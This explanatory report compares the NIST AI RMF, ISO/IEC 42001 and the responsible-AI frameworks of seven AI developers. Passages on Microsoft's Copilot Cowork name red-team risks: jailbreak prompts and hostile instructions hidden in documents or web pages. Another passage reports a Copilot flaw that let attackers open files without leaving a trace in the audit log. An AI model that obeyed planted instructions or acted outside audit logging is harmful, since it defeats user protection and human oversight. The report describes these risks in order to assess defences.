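# How companies' voluntary responsible-AI frameworks relate to NIST and ISO/IEC standards

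## Company principles, voluntary frameworks, standards and laws

"Responsible AI" is the usual name for the policies and checks organisations use to try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, fair and lawful. Large developers write much of this material themselves. A developer's principles, internal rules, templates and review steps make up its company framework. Most large developers also say that their frameworks follow one of two outside texts. One is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. The other is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in December 2023 by two non-governmental bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

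Neither text is a law, but companies and their customers cite both alongside statutes, and a reader could easily mistake the phrase "aligned with NIST" in a company report for a statement of legal compliance. The value of such a phrase depends on what the cited text recommends or requires, and on whether anyone can act when the company falls short.

### Who writes the documents and who can enforce them

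| Kind of document | Who writes it | Who can enforce it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company principles | The company's leadership | Nobody directly | The values the company professes |
| Company rules | The company's policy, legal and engineering staff | The company's own managers | Its teams and products |
| Government guidance, such as the NIST AI RMF | A public agency, usually after consultation | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | How an organisation handles AI risk over a system's life |
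| International standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | Certification bodies, over firms that want a certificate; customers, through contracts | How an organisation runs its AI work |
| Statutes, such as the EU AI Act | Legislatures | Regulators and courts | AI systems, and the parties that supply or use them |

Company principles are short public statements of values. Microsoft's six, for example, are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Principles this general do not commit a company to a particular test or threshold, and the company can change them at any time.

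Company rules go further than company principles. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that the company has published, requires product teams to take specific steps, such as completing an impact assessment, a structured record of whom a system may affect, how it may harm or help them, and what the team will do about it. Frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish for severe risks from their most capable models, are also company rules. A manager can hold up a launch that breaks such a rule, but an outsider usually cannot unless a statute, a regulator's order or a contract has made the rule an external obligation, meaning a duty that someone other than the company sets and can enforce.

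The NIST AI RMF is the leading example of government guidance. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, classes it as non-binding, and NIST does not penalise companies that ignore it. However, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the NIST, ISO/IEC and EU texts, observes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline, and that it has entered state law.

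International standards are voluntary too, but a company can ask an independent body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, and that body can refuse or withdraw a certificate. The body has no power over companies that never apply. Statutes also bind companies that would not volunteer, and fines under the EU AI Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The documents also differ, less obviously, in what they govern. Dhiman gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with an AI model, which can be assessed under all three outside texts. EU law classes the model as high-risk because credit scoring is on a list of high-risk uses, whatever the bank's own tests find. A bank that follows the NIST AI RMF measures the risk in context and may well conclude that little of it remains once safeguards are in place. An auditor who applies ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether the bank has a working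 process for assessing models like this one. These three findings can differ and all be correct. Dhiman advises recording each separately so that a low internal risk measurement doesn't replace the legal classification.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency gathered views through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It did not tie the framework to any industry or application, so that organisations of any size and in any sector could use it.

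NIST's framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. It treats AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that harm can come from the people who operate a system and where they use it, as well as from the software. For example, a model that performs well in a laboratory may cause harm in a hospital where nobody has time to question its output. Much of the framework is therefore about context and organisation, with fairly little about engineering models.

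NIST divided its AI Risk Management Framework into two parts. Part 1 describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. A valid and reliable system does what its intended use requires and keeps doing so under the conditions it will meet. NIST treats this as the base for the other characteristics, which is sensible because a hiring tool that cannot predict job performance is of little use even if it is secure or well explained. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A secure and resilient system withstands attacks and unexpected events, and recovers from those it cannot withstand.

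The remaining four characteristics have more to do with the people who use the system or are affected by it. "Accountable and transparent" means that those people can get information about the system and its outputs, and that somebody answers for the results. "Explainable and interpretable" covers how a system arrived at an output and what the output means to the person who has to act on it. A privacy-enhanced system protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by collecting less data about them. For "fair, with harmful bias managed", NIST looks for bias in institutions and human judgment as well as in data and algorithms, so a statistically balanced dataset does not by itself make a system fair.

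These aims can conflict. A lender that collects no data on ethnicity protects its applicants' privacy, but it will find it hard to test whether its model treats ethnic groups alike. NIST leaves the seven aims unranked and asks organisations to measure the trade-offs so that managers have evidence for their decisions.

Part 2 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), sets out what an organisation should do. It has four functions, split into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

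| Function | Purpose | Categories, with number of subcategories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set up policies, roles and culture | Policies and processes (7); accountability and training (3); workforce diversity and oversight roles (2); risk culture (3); engagement with outsiders (2); third-party software and data (2) | 19 |
| Map | Understand the system and its setting | Context (6); type of system (3); capabilities, benefits and costs (5); third-party components (2); impacts on people and society (2) | 18 |
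| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Methods and metrics (3); evaluation against the trustworthy characteristics (13); tracking over time (3); feedback on the measurements (3) | 22 |
| Manage | Decide, respond and follow up | Setting priorities and responding (4); raising benefits and reducing harm (4); third-party risks (2); recovery, communication and monitoring (3) | 13 |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to a single system. The bank starts with Govern. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and staff keep an inventory of the AI systems in use and write a procedure for retiring old ones. When the credit-scoring project starts, the team moves to Map. It records the model's purpose, users and knowledge limits, the laws that apply, and how employees will oversee the model's output. It then estimates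 the likelihood and size of each impact, using past experience with similar systems, public reports of incidents and comments from people outside the team. By the end of Map, the bank should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build the model.

If the answer is yes, Measure begins. The team tests the model in conditions close to those of real lending and evaluates its security, privacy and bias, among other things. NIST wants the team to document the risks it cannot measure as well. It also wants people who did not build the model, whether colleagues or independent assessors, to take part in regular reviews. Under Manage, the bank decides whether to go ahead. It can reduce, transfer (to an insurer, say), avoid or accept each high-priority risk. It documents the remaining risk and gives named people the means and the responsibility to switch the model off if it behaves in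 unintended ways. After launch, the bank monitors the model, tells affected people about errors, and returns to Map when circumstances change.

These practices are sound, but the wording of the subcategories suggests that they constrain a company only loosely. NIST phrased each one as an outcome. Map 1.5 reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST does not set a tolerance here or anywhere else. Measure 2.6 then calls for an organisation to demonstrate that the remaining risk stays within that tolerance, which is a limit the organisation chose itself. A cautious bank and a reckless one could both satisfy the two subcategories, provided that each wrote down its limit and kept to it.

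Users can also choose how much of the Core to adopt. NIST writes that the actions in it are not a checklist, that some organisations may select from among the categories, and that the functions can be carried out in almost any order once governance is in place. A company that says it follows the NIST AI RMF might therefore have applied all 72 subcategories or only a dozen. NIST does not certify organisations against the framework, so the evidence for the claim is whatever the company provides. Dhiman calls this "self-attested alignment". The framework is deliberately flexible because a hospital and a chatbot developer face different risks, and fixed tests would soon have become outdated as the field changed. But readers learn very little from a statement of alignment unless the company says which subcategories it applied, to which systems, and with what results.

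NIST supplements the Core with an online Playbook of suggested actions for each subcategory and with crosswalks, which are tables that match the items of one framework or standard to those of another. Both are voluntary, like the framework.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST adapts the framework to particular settings through profiles, which explain what its functions, categories and subcategories involve for one sector, use or technology. The best known, NIST AI 600-1, covers generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. NIST published it on 26 July 2024. Its full title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, is easy to confuse with that of the parent document. President Biden had ordered the profile in Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order was revoked in January 2025, but NIST still offers the profile to users of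 the framework.

The profile defines twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse. NIST suggests one way of grouping them, by where the trouble starts. Some risks come from the model or its construction:

- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods, which most people know as hallucination
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- harmful bias or homogenization, the latter meaning outputs that grow too alike
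- value chain and component integration, such as data or software from suppliers that nobody can trace

Others come from the way people use the system, or misuse it:

- information or capabilities that help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic images of child sexual abuse
- information integrity, chiefly disinformation on a large scale
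- information security, which covers both help for hackers and attacks on the AI system itself
- human-AI configuration, such as excessive reliance on a system or emotional entanglement with it

Environmental impacts and intellectual property fall on society more broadly. Data privacy, the twelfth risk, belongs to all three groups.

NIST links each risk to the trustworthy characteristics it threatens. It then proposes more than two hundred actions, each attached to a subcategory of the Core. The first, under Govern 1.1, is to align the development and use of generative AI with applicable law, including privacy and copyright law. A company that works through the list gets something closer to a programme of work than the Core alone provides, although the actions are still suggestions.

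The profile's coverage is uneven, and NIST explains why. The public working group behind it concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and most of the suggested actions concern those four subjects. NIST also limited the profile to risks for which evidence existed in 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That was a defensible choice for a guidance document, but it has dated quickly. On biological weapons, for example, NIST relied on research in which language models gave attack planners minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. Those studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The profile is also less suited to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, because NIST wrote it mainly with content generation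 in mind. Dhiman lists agents among the subjects that the NIST, ISO/IEC and EU texts all address only partly.

### The revision of the NIST text

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, as much for political reasons as for technical ones. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has since noted above its online copy that a revision is in progress. No revised version had appeared by early December 2026, so companies that cite the framework are still citing the January 2023 text.

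How much will change depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. None of the 72 subcategories contains the word "misinformation" or the phrase "climate change". The clearest target is Govern 3, on prioritizing diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that handles AI risk. Map 1.2, under which teams should reflect demographic diversity, would probably change too. If NIST reads the instruction broadly, it might also revise Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and running models. It is harder to predict what will happen to the subcategory on fairness and bias, which concerns how a system treats people rather than whom a company hires.

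The Generative AI Profile could lose more material if NIST applies the same instruction to it. Its twelve risks include environmental impacts and information integrity, and the definition of information integrity explicitly mentions misinformation.

Even modest deletions would make work for companies, because their crosswalks cite subcategories by number. Govern 3 also has a subcategory on a different subject, the division of roles between people and AI systems. If NIST removed the whole category, it would have to move that subcategory elsewhere, and every table that cites it would need correcting.

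NIST has continued to extend the framework. Its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces a concept note of 7 April 2026 for another profile, this one for critical infrastructure operators.

Recent NIST documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" for the technology that older ones call "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change follows an executive order for federal agencies that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, applies to official communications and other non-statutory documents, and leaves older documents as they are. In November 2026, NIST announced a report on handling failures and attacks, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and asked for comments on a draft about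 measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The risk management framework has kept its old name.

### ISO/IEC 42001

While NIST describes good handling of AI risk, ISO/IEC 42001 specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records through which an organisation governs its AI work. Companies have long run similar systems for product quality under ISO 9001 and for information security under ISO/IEC 27001, and the AI standard shares their structure. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 27001 already has the internal audits, document controls and management reviews that ISO/IEC 42001 calls for, and can extend them to AI.

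The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions.

Clauses 4 to 6 cover planning. Under clause 4, the organisation determines its circumstances and its role, since a firm that develops models has different responsibilities from one that buys them. It also sets the scope of its management system, which may be the whole company or a single product line. Under clause 5, on leadership, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Under clause 6, the organisation defines how it will assess and treat risks, and how it will assess the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society. Risk assessment and impact assessment are separate, which matters because a system that poses little risk to the company selling it can still pose a serious risk to people it assesses wrongly.

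Clauses 7 and 8 are the "Do" part of the cycle. The organisation provides money, skilled people and documentation, then carries out the assessments it planned and repeats them at intervals or after significant changes. Clause 9 is the "Check" part, carried out through monitoring, internal audits and a periodic review by top management. Clause 10 covers action on the results, after which the cycle starts again. When something has gone wrong, the organisation corrects it, looks for the cause and adjusts the system to prevent a recurrence.

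Alongside the clauses, Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a specific measure that reduces a risk, such as a documented review or a test. The objectives concern AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. The life cycle has the most controls, with nine that range from setting objectives for responsible development to keeping event logs. Other controls cover the provenance of data and a channel for staff to report concerns.

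Annex B explains how to put each control into practice, Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D discusses using the standard in particular sectors.

In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The standard's clauses use "shall", so an organisation that skips its internal audits does not conform, and an auditor can record the failure. The advice in Annex B uses "should", so an organisation may reach the same end by another route. The controls in Annex A also use "shall", but an organisation need not adopt all 38. It decides which controls its own risks call for, which can include controls of its own, and compares its choice with the annex to see whether it has overlooked anything. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, where it lists the controls it applies and justifies those it leaves out.

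ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to record which controls it left out and why, in a document called the Statement of Applicability. The NIST framework has no equivalent requirement, so a company can skip a subcategory without saying so. The written record makes certification possible, in which an independent body audits an organisation and confirms that it meets the standard within a stated scope. The benefit to outsiders is limited because companies do not have to publish the Statement of Applicability, and ISO and IEC charge for the standard, while the NIST framework is free to download.

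The "shall" clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 require an organisation to assess its risks and decide how much risk it will accept, but they set no maximum error rate or limit on bias, and they don't list systems that nobody should build. According to Dhiman, the meaning of "high" or "unacceptable" risk has to come from context, a contract or law. ISO/IEC 42001 is much stricter about procedure than the NIST AI RMF, but neither specifies what level of risk is tolerable.

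The NIST and ISO/IEC texts work reasonably well together. Dhiman suggests that a company start with the ISO/IEC management system as the overall structure, use the NIST functions as its method for handling risk, and treat the EU AI Act, where it applies, as the legal minimum. The proposal is conceptual, and Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it in long-term field studies, but it fits what each document was designed to do. The management system ensures that somebody carries out a risk assessment and keeps the results, while the NIST Core gives more guidance on what to assess.

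### The companion standards

ISO and IEC have published several other standards that supplement ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk, adapted from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, is guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment, what to examine and how to document it. ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, who must show that they allow enough time for each audit and that their auditors understand AI.

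## How large developers' responsible-AI frameworks compare

NIST and ISO/IEC both leave each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept and who makes that decision, so readers have to consult a developer's own framework to learn what it has decided. This section compares the frameworks of seven developers: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM, Meta, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). It covers the principles each company states, the internal rules that bind its staff, who reviews a release and whether they can stop it, how the company handles unusually sensitive uses and systems already on the market, and how much of this it publishes.

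Microsoft and Google publish long annual reports on responsible AI, OpenAI and Anthropic write mostly about severe risks from their most capable models, and Amazon, IBM and Meta explain much less about how their rules work from day to day. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft has documented its system most fully. The system starts with the six principles listed earlier, and Microsoft treats transparency and accountability as the foundation for the other four. The company wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 to turn the principles into instructions for product teams, and published a second version in 2022. Microsoft said it did this because laws had not caught up with AI and engineers needed concrete guidance in the meantime.

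The second version of Microsoft's framework divides each principle into goals, and each goal into numbered requirements. A team starts with an impact assessment, usually while it is still defining the product, and reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. The assessment also identifies "Sensitive Uses", which the team reports to the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the programme centrally, and "Restricted Uses", which have their own requirements.

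The team then writes Responsible Release Criteria, the results the system should achieve before launch. Under the fairness goal, a team building a speech recognition product would set a minimum accuracy for every demographic group and a maximum gap between groups, then test against both.

Microsoft lets the team set the numbers for its criteria, and missing a criterion does not automatically stop a launch. Under the human oversight goal, for instance, a team that falls short must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. On fairness, the team must try to improve the design, record any factors that justify the remaining differences, and tell customers which groups may get worse results. These duties are more precise than anything in the NIST Core, but they mainly require teams to notice, discuss and disclose shortfalls. Microsoft is stricter about systems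 that do not work. If evidence shows that a product is unfit for a stated use, the team must either withdraw that use from its marketing and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

### The 2026 version of the Standard

Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard and explains the new structure in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The older version suited products with one model and one defined use, but many current products combine several models with outside tools and data, and some act as agents. Microsoft had filled the gaps with separate requirements for generative AI from 2023 and guidance in 2024 and 2025 on subjects such as agents that operate a computer. For the rewrite, it consulted more than 80 employees from over 30 teams and reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

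The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds and sets requirements for models, the platform services on which customers build, and finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, which had no equivalent in earlier versions, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers through its own websites and products. A team deploying one of these must study the developer's documentation, assess the risks of its own intended use, write an incident plan, and record why it accepted any remaining risk.

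Within the Developer Chapter, core requirements apply to everything in a layer, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models or agents. One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Teams must keep these systems from behaving too much like a person and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company can revise scenario requirements as capabilities and risks change, while the core requirements always apply.

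That flexibility is sensible given how quickly products are changing, but it makes publication more important, and Microsoft has become less open about its rules. It released the 2022 text in full, but the full text of the rebuilt version does not appear to be public. Microsoft's announcement and web pages describe the new structure without linking to the requirements. Outsiders therefore cannot check, for example, whether a team that misses its release criteria may still launch with a plan for managing the gap.

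### How a Microsoft product reaches release

Under the current process, an employee answers a short set of factual questions about a planned product, and software assigns the requirements that match its level of risk. A product also goes to the Sensitive Uses team if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system prioritises access to healthcare
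- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might
- restrict human rights, as cameras with computer vision in public spaces could

Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in a user's Microsoft 365 account, went through this review. Microsoft says Cowork qualified because of its agentic capabilities. None of the three criteria mentions agents, so the reviewers evidently read them broadly. The reviewers and the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, identified the main risks, including prompts that trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, hostile instructions hidden in documents or web pages, and inaccuracy.

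The product team then tested Cowork against these risks and added safeguards. Cowork can access only what its user can access, and it must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released it to an early-access group in March 2026 and to customers generally in June. The company reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks but gives no figures or baseline.

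Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own health records, had a wider evaluation. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries helped assess it before Microsoft opened it to selected American adults in May 2026. The reviewers worried most about answers that lacked a credible medical source or missed something important the user had not mentioned. A person who complains of calf pain, for example, may not think to mention a recent long flight. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions.

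A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sits above the product teams and holds oversight meetings every quarter. A committee of the board of directors also follows the programme. In describing its pre-release reviews, Microsoft says that central reviewers verify that teams have dealt with the risks, but it does not name anyone with the power to refuse a launch. It does say that staff cannot deploy a third-party application for a Restricted Use, and that the team behind a customer-support agent on its website halts deployment if the agent fails automated quality tests.

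After releasing a product, Microsoft monitors logs for attacks and follows set procedures for 13 kinds of incident. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one incident, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on, a fault that checks before release had missed. Microsoft says it had captured the activity in a separate system. It reports that it searched more than 90 million records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the log.

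### What Microsoft's review counts leave out

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft counted more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Over 30% of the sensitive cases involved agents or similar forms of autonomy. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so that year accounts for almost a quarter of the total.

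The figures are good evidence that the process exists and handles many cases. It is hard to judge from them how strict the process is, because Microsoft does not report how many products its reviewers rejected, delayed or changed. It also does not estimate how many launches should have gone to review but did not. What the 2,500 counts is a little unclear too, since Microsoft describes it in one place as reviews it conducted and in another as cases that teams submitted for guidance. The total could also be rising for several reasons, including riskier products, broader criteria and staff getting better at spotting sensitive cases.

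A low rejection rate could mean that the review process is lenient, or that teams know the rules well and drop their worst ideas before review. Still, outsiders would learn far more from the rate and a few anonymised refusals than from the number of cases.

### Google's principles and launch reviews

Google adopted its first AI principles in 2018 and rewrote them in February 2025. The current *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation; responsible development and deployment; and collaborative progress. The first and third are mostly about building AI and helping others to build it, while the second covers safety, privacy and unfair bias. Microsoft's six principles, by contrast, all describe qualities that a system or its makers should have.

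Google's main test is whether "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". This test rules out no particular use in advance. The 2018 version of Google's framework had exclusions for weapons and surveillance, but the company removed them in a later rewrite, as SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) describes.

Google's internal requirements are more specific than its principles. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) separates requirements for models from those for applications. Model teams must filter training data for quality, test the model's performance and compliance with policy, and document how they trained it. Requirements for applications depend on the product, its users and what it can produce. An application that generates images or video must include a robust way of marking its output as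 AI-made, such as Google's SynthID watermark. An application open to children may need parental supervision features.

Google is also clearer than Microsoft about who decides on launches. In 2025 it wrote that executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI examine the test results and remaining risks "before making a launch decision". Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, as the body that approves model releases. Applications go through central expert reviews and several forums of their own. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, only advises on long-term questions.

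Google does not explain who sits on the Launch Review forum, whether a senior executive can overrule it, or how often it has refused a model. Unlike Microsoft, Google does not describe a single route for sensitive uses, although it applies stricter protocols to products for people under 18. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credits Google with pre-launch ethics reviews and impact assessments by its Trust and Safety staff, but relies on Google's own technical paper on its Gemini models.

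After a launch, Google combines automated checks with human review. It studies usage logs, asks for user feedback and monitors social media for problems. Google reports that one of its red teams completed over 350 exercises in 2025, while Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations that year. These counts aren't directly comparable because neither company defines its unit, and a single operation could take an afternoon or a month.

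### Amazon, IBM and Meta

Amazon states its values at some length but says little about how it enforces them. Amazon's *Our approach* sets out eight priorities: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. AWS, its cloud business, uses similar headings in *Responsible AI* and briefly defines each one. It defines fairness, for instance, as "considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders", which a team could do without changing anything.

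Amazon adds that security, privacy, science, engineering, policy and legal staff all contribute to its approach. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* describes how the group developing the company's most advanced models tries to anticipate risks, teach models to handle ambiguous requests, and build systems that can adapt. None of these general accounts identifies who approves a release or explains what happens when a model falls short. Much of the AWS material is for customers building their own AI systems, so it partly describes products for sale.

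The same difficulty arises with IBM. Its long-standing principles hold that AI should augment human intelligence, that data belong to their creator, and that AI should be transparent and explainable. An internal ethics board reviews difficult uses. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored companies against their 2023 commitments, gave IBM no credit on several security practices, including limits on which staff can access a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model). The paper notes that IBM sells related security services to clients but does not clearly disclose that it uses these practices in training its own Granite models. The scores measure disclosure, so IBM may well protect its models properly, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

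In 2021, when it was still called Facebook, Meta published five "pillars" of responsible AI: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. Its more detailed public rules are in its frontier safety framework, which covers severe risks. Neither sets out in detail how Meta reviews ordinary AI products for less severe harms.

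### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic were founded as AI laboratories, and their frontier safety frameworks cover much of what a general responsible-AI programme covers at Microsoft. These frameworks give more weight to a model's capabilities than to a customer's intended use. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon will get close attention, while an unremarkable model that screens job applicants may not, even though Microsoft's criteria would probably class the screening model as sensitive.

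At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the most serious risks, but the company's leaders can override it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the board of directors could reverse the leaders' decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended removing the leaders' power to override the group in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It also credited OpenAI with strong external testing, comparatively broad risk assessment, and regular reports on how it disrupts malicious uses of its systems.

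A nonprofit foundation is meant to oversee OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as profit. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, sees early signs that the foundation is providing less oversight than intended under OpenAI's restructuring agreements, and suspects that it lacks the staff and access to do more. The group concedes that much of the relevant information is not public, so its concern is reasonable but unproven.

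Anthropic's October 2024 framework let the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on its most important safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute praises the company for a comparatively detailed framework, for committing to third-party audits, and for publishing its models' behavior specifications and standing instructions. It urges Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause that the company weakened in version 3.0 and to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

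### Which elements recur

In the table, "stated" means a company names an element or commits to it, and "described in operation" means it also explains the steps or reports results. Neither label means an outsider has verified the practice. "Not found" means only that the public material compared here contains no clear account of the element. For Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, the entries on rules and reviews are based mainly on frontier safety frameworks.

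| Element | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | IBM | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Internal rules for staff | Described in operation | Described in operation | Stated | Not found | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Review before release | Described in operation | Described in operation | Stated | Stated | Stated | Described in operation | Described in operation |
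| Named person or body that decides on releases | Not found | Stated | Not found | Not found | Not found | Stated | Stated |
| Extra review for sensitive uses | Described in operation | Stated | Not found | Stated | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Monitoring after release | Described in operation | Described in operation | Stated | Not found | Not found | Described in operation | Described in operation |
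| Latest report under the Hiroshima Process | October 2026 | 2026, probably | October 2025 | None listed | None listed | October 2026 | October 2026 |

All seven companies state principles, and safety, fairness, privacy and transparency recur under slightly different names. Most also describe some form of testing and review before release. Any developer would publicly endorse safety and fairness, so comparing principles gives a customer little basis for choosing a supplier.

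The frameworks differ first in what triggers extra scrutiny. Microsoft looks at how people will use a system and whom it could hurt, while OpenAI and Anthropic look mainly at what the model can do. Google does some of each, with capability thresholds for models and separate requirements for applications. Reviewers who start from the intended use may miss a dangerous ability that nobody planned to sell. Starting from capabilities, they may pass over a weak model used in a job where its mistakes could do serious harm. A large company probably needs both approaches, and Microsoft and Google now have both in their written policies.

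The power to block a release matters most, but the public documents give the least detail about it. Google names a forum that approves models. OpenAI has expert advisers whom executives can overrule. Microsoft describes an elaborate review but doesn't name anyone who can block a release. Leaving the decision with executives is defensible because they answer for the whole company and can weigh evidence that a specialist group may not see, but they are also under the most pressure to launch. A formal veto for safety staff would help only partly, because executives usually appoint those staff and can replace them. The veto would be stronger if the company had to tell its board or the public each time somebody overrode a safety recommendation.

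Monitoring also varies for a more technical reason. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. When it releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it has no logs of how others use it and cannot recall the copies. Several of the seven have released models this way. For these models, the company has to rely almost entirely on its review before release, and a general promise to monitor them afterward means much less.

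### Principles and frameworks beyond the seven companies

Research on larger groups suggests that this pattern is general. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 sets of principles from companies, governments and other bodies. They found the documents converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed considerably in how they interpreted these principles, why they considered them important, and how they proposed to apply them. Although the study predates the current generation of AI, the seven developers still use similar terms for different procedures.

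*A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers a more practical kind of document. It sorts about 40 frameworks by the subjects they concentrate on and the teams that could use them. The need for such a guide suggests that one framework can't easily replace another. For example, a company can follow a framework written for engineers and still have no plan for who should approve a launch. The matrix helps organisations choose a framework but was not designed to test whether they follow it.

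### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The best recent evidence on what companies report comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code, and it publishes the answers.

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. The 24 organisations ranged from large developers to firms with fewer than ten staff. Nine were Japanese and seven were American. The questionnaire for these reports had 39 questions, on topics including risk assessment, security, governance and labels for AI-generated content, and set no length or format. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some covered the whole company,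 while others mixed company policy with details of particular models.

The answers were therefore hard to compare and verify. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate practices they had already adopted from those they were planning or trying out. Companies described their red teaming but rarely gave error rates or other results. This was partly because many of the questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. The large model developers had the most to report, but some of them relied heavily on links to their own policy documents and were vague about how those policies worked in practice.

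Google's 2025 report says the company "may" run its early warning tests more often if a model's abilities are growing quickly, and "may" bring in additional outside evaluators. Both steps would be sensible, but these statements don't specify what Google will do or what it did with its last model.

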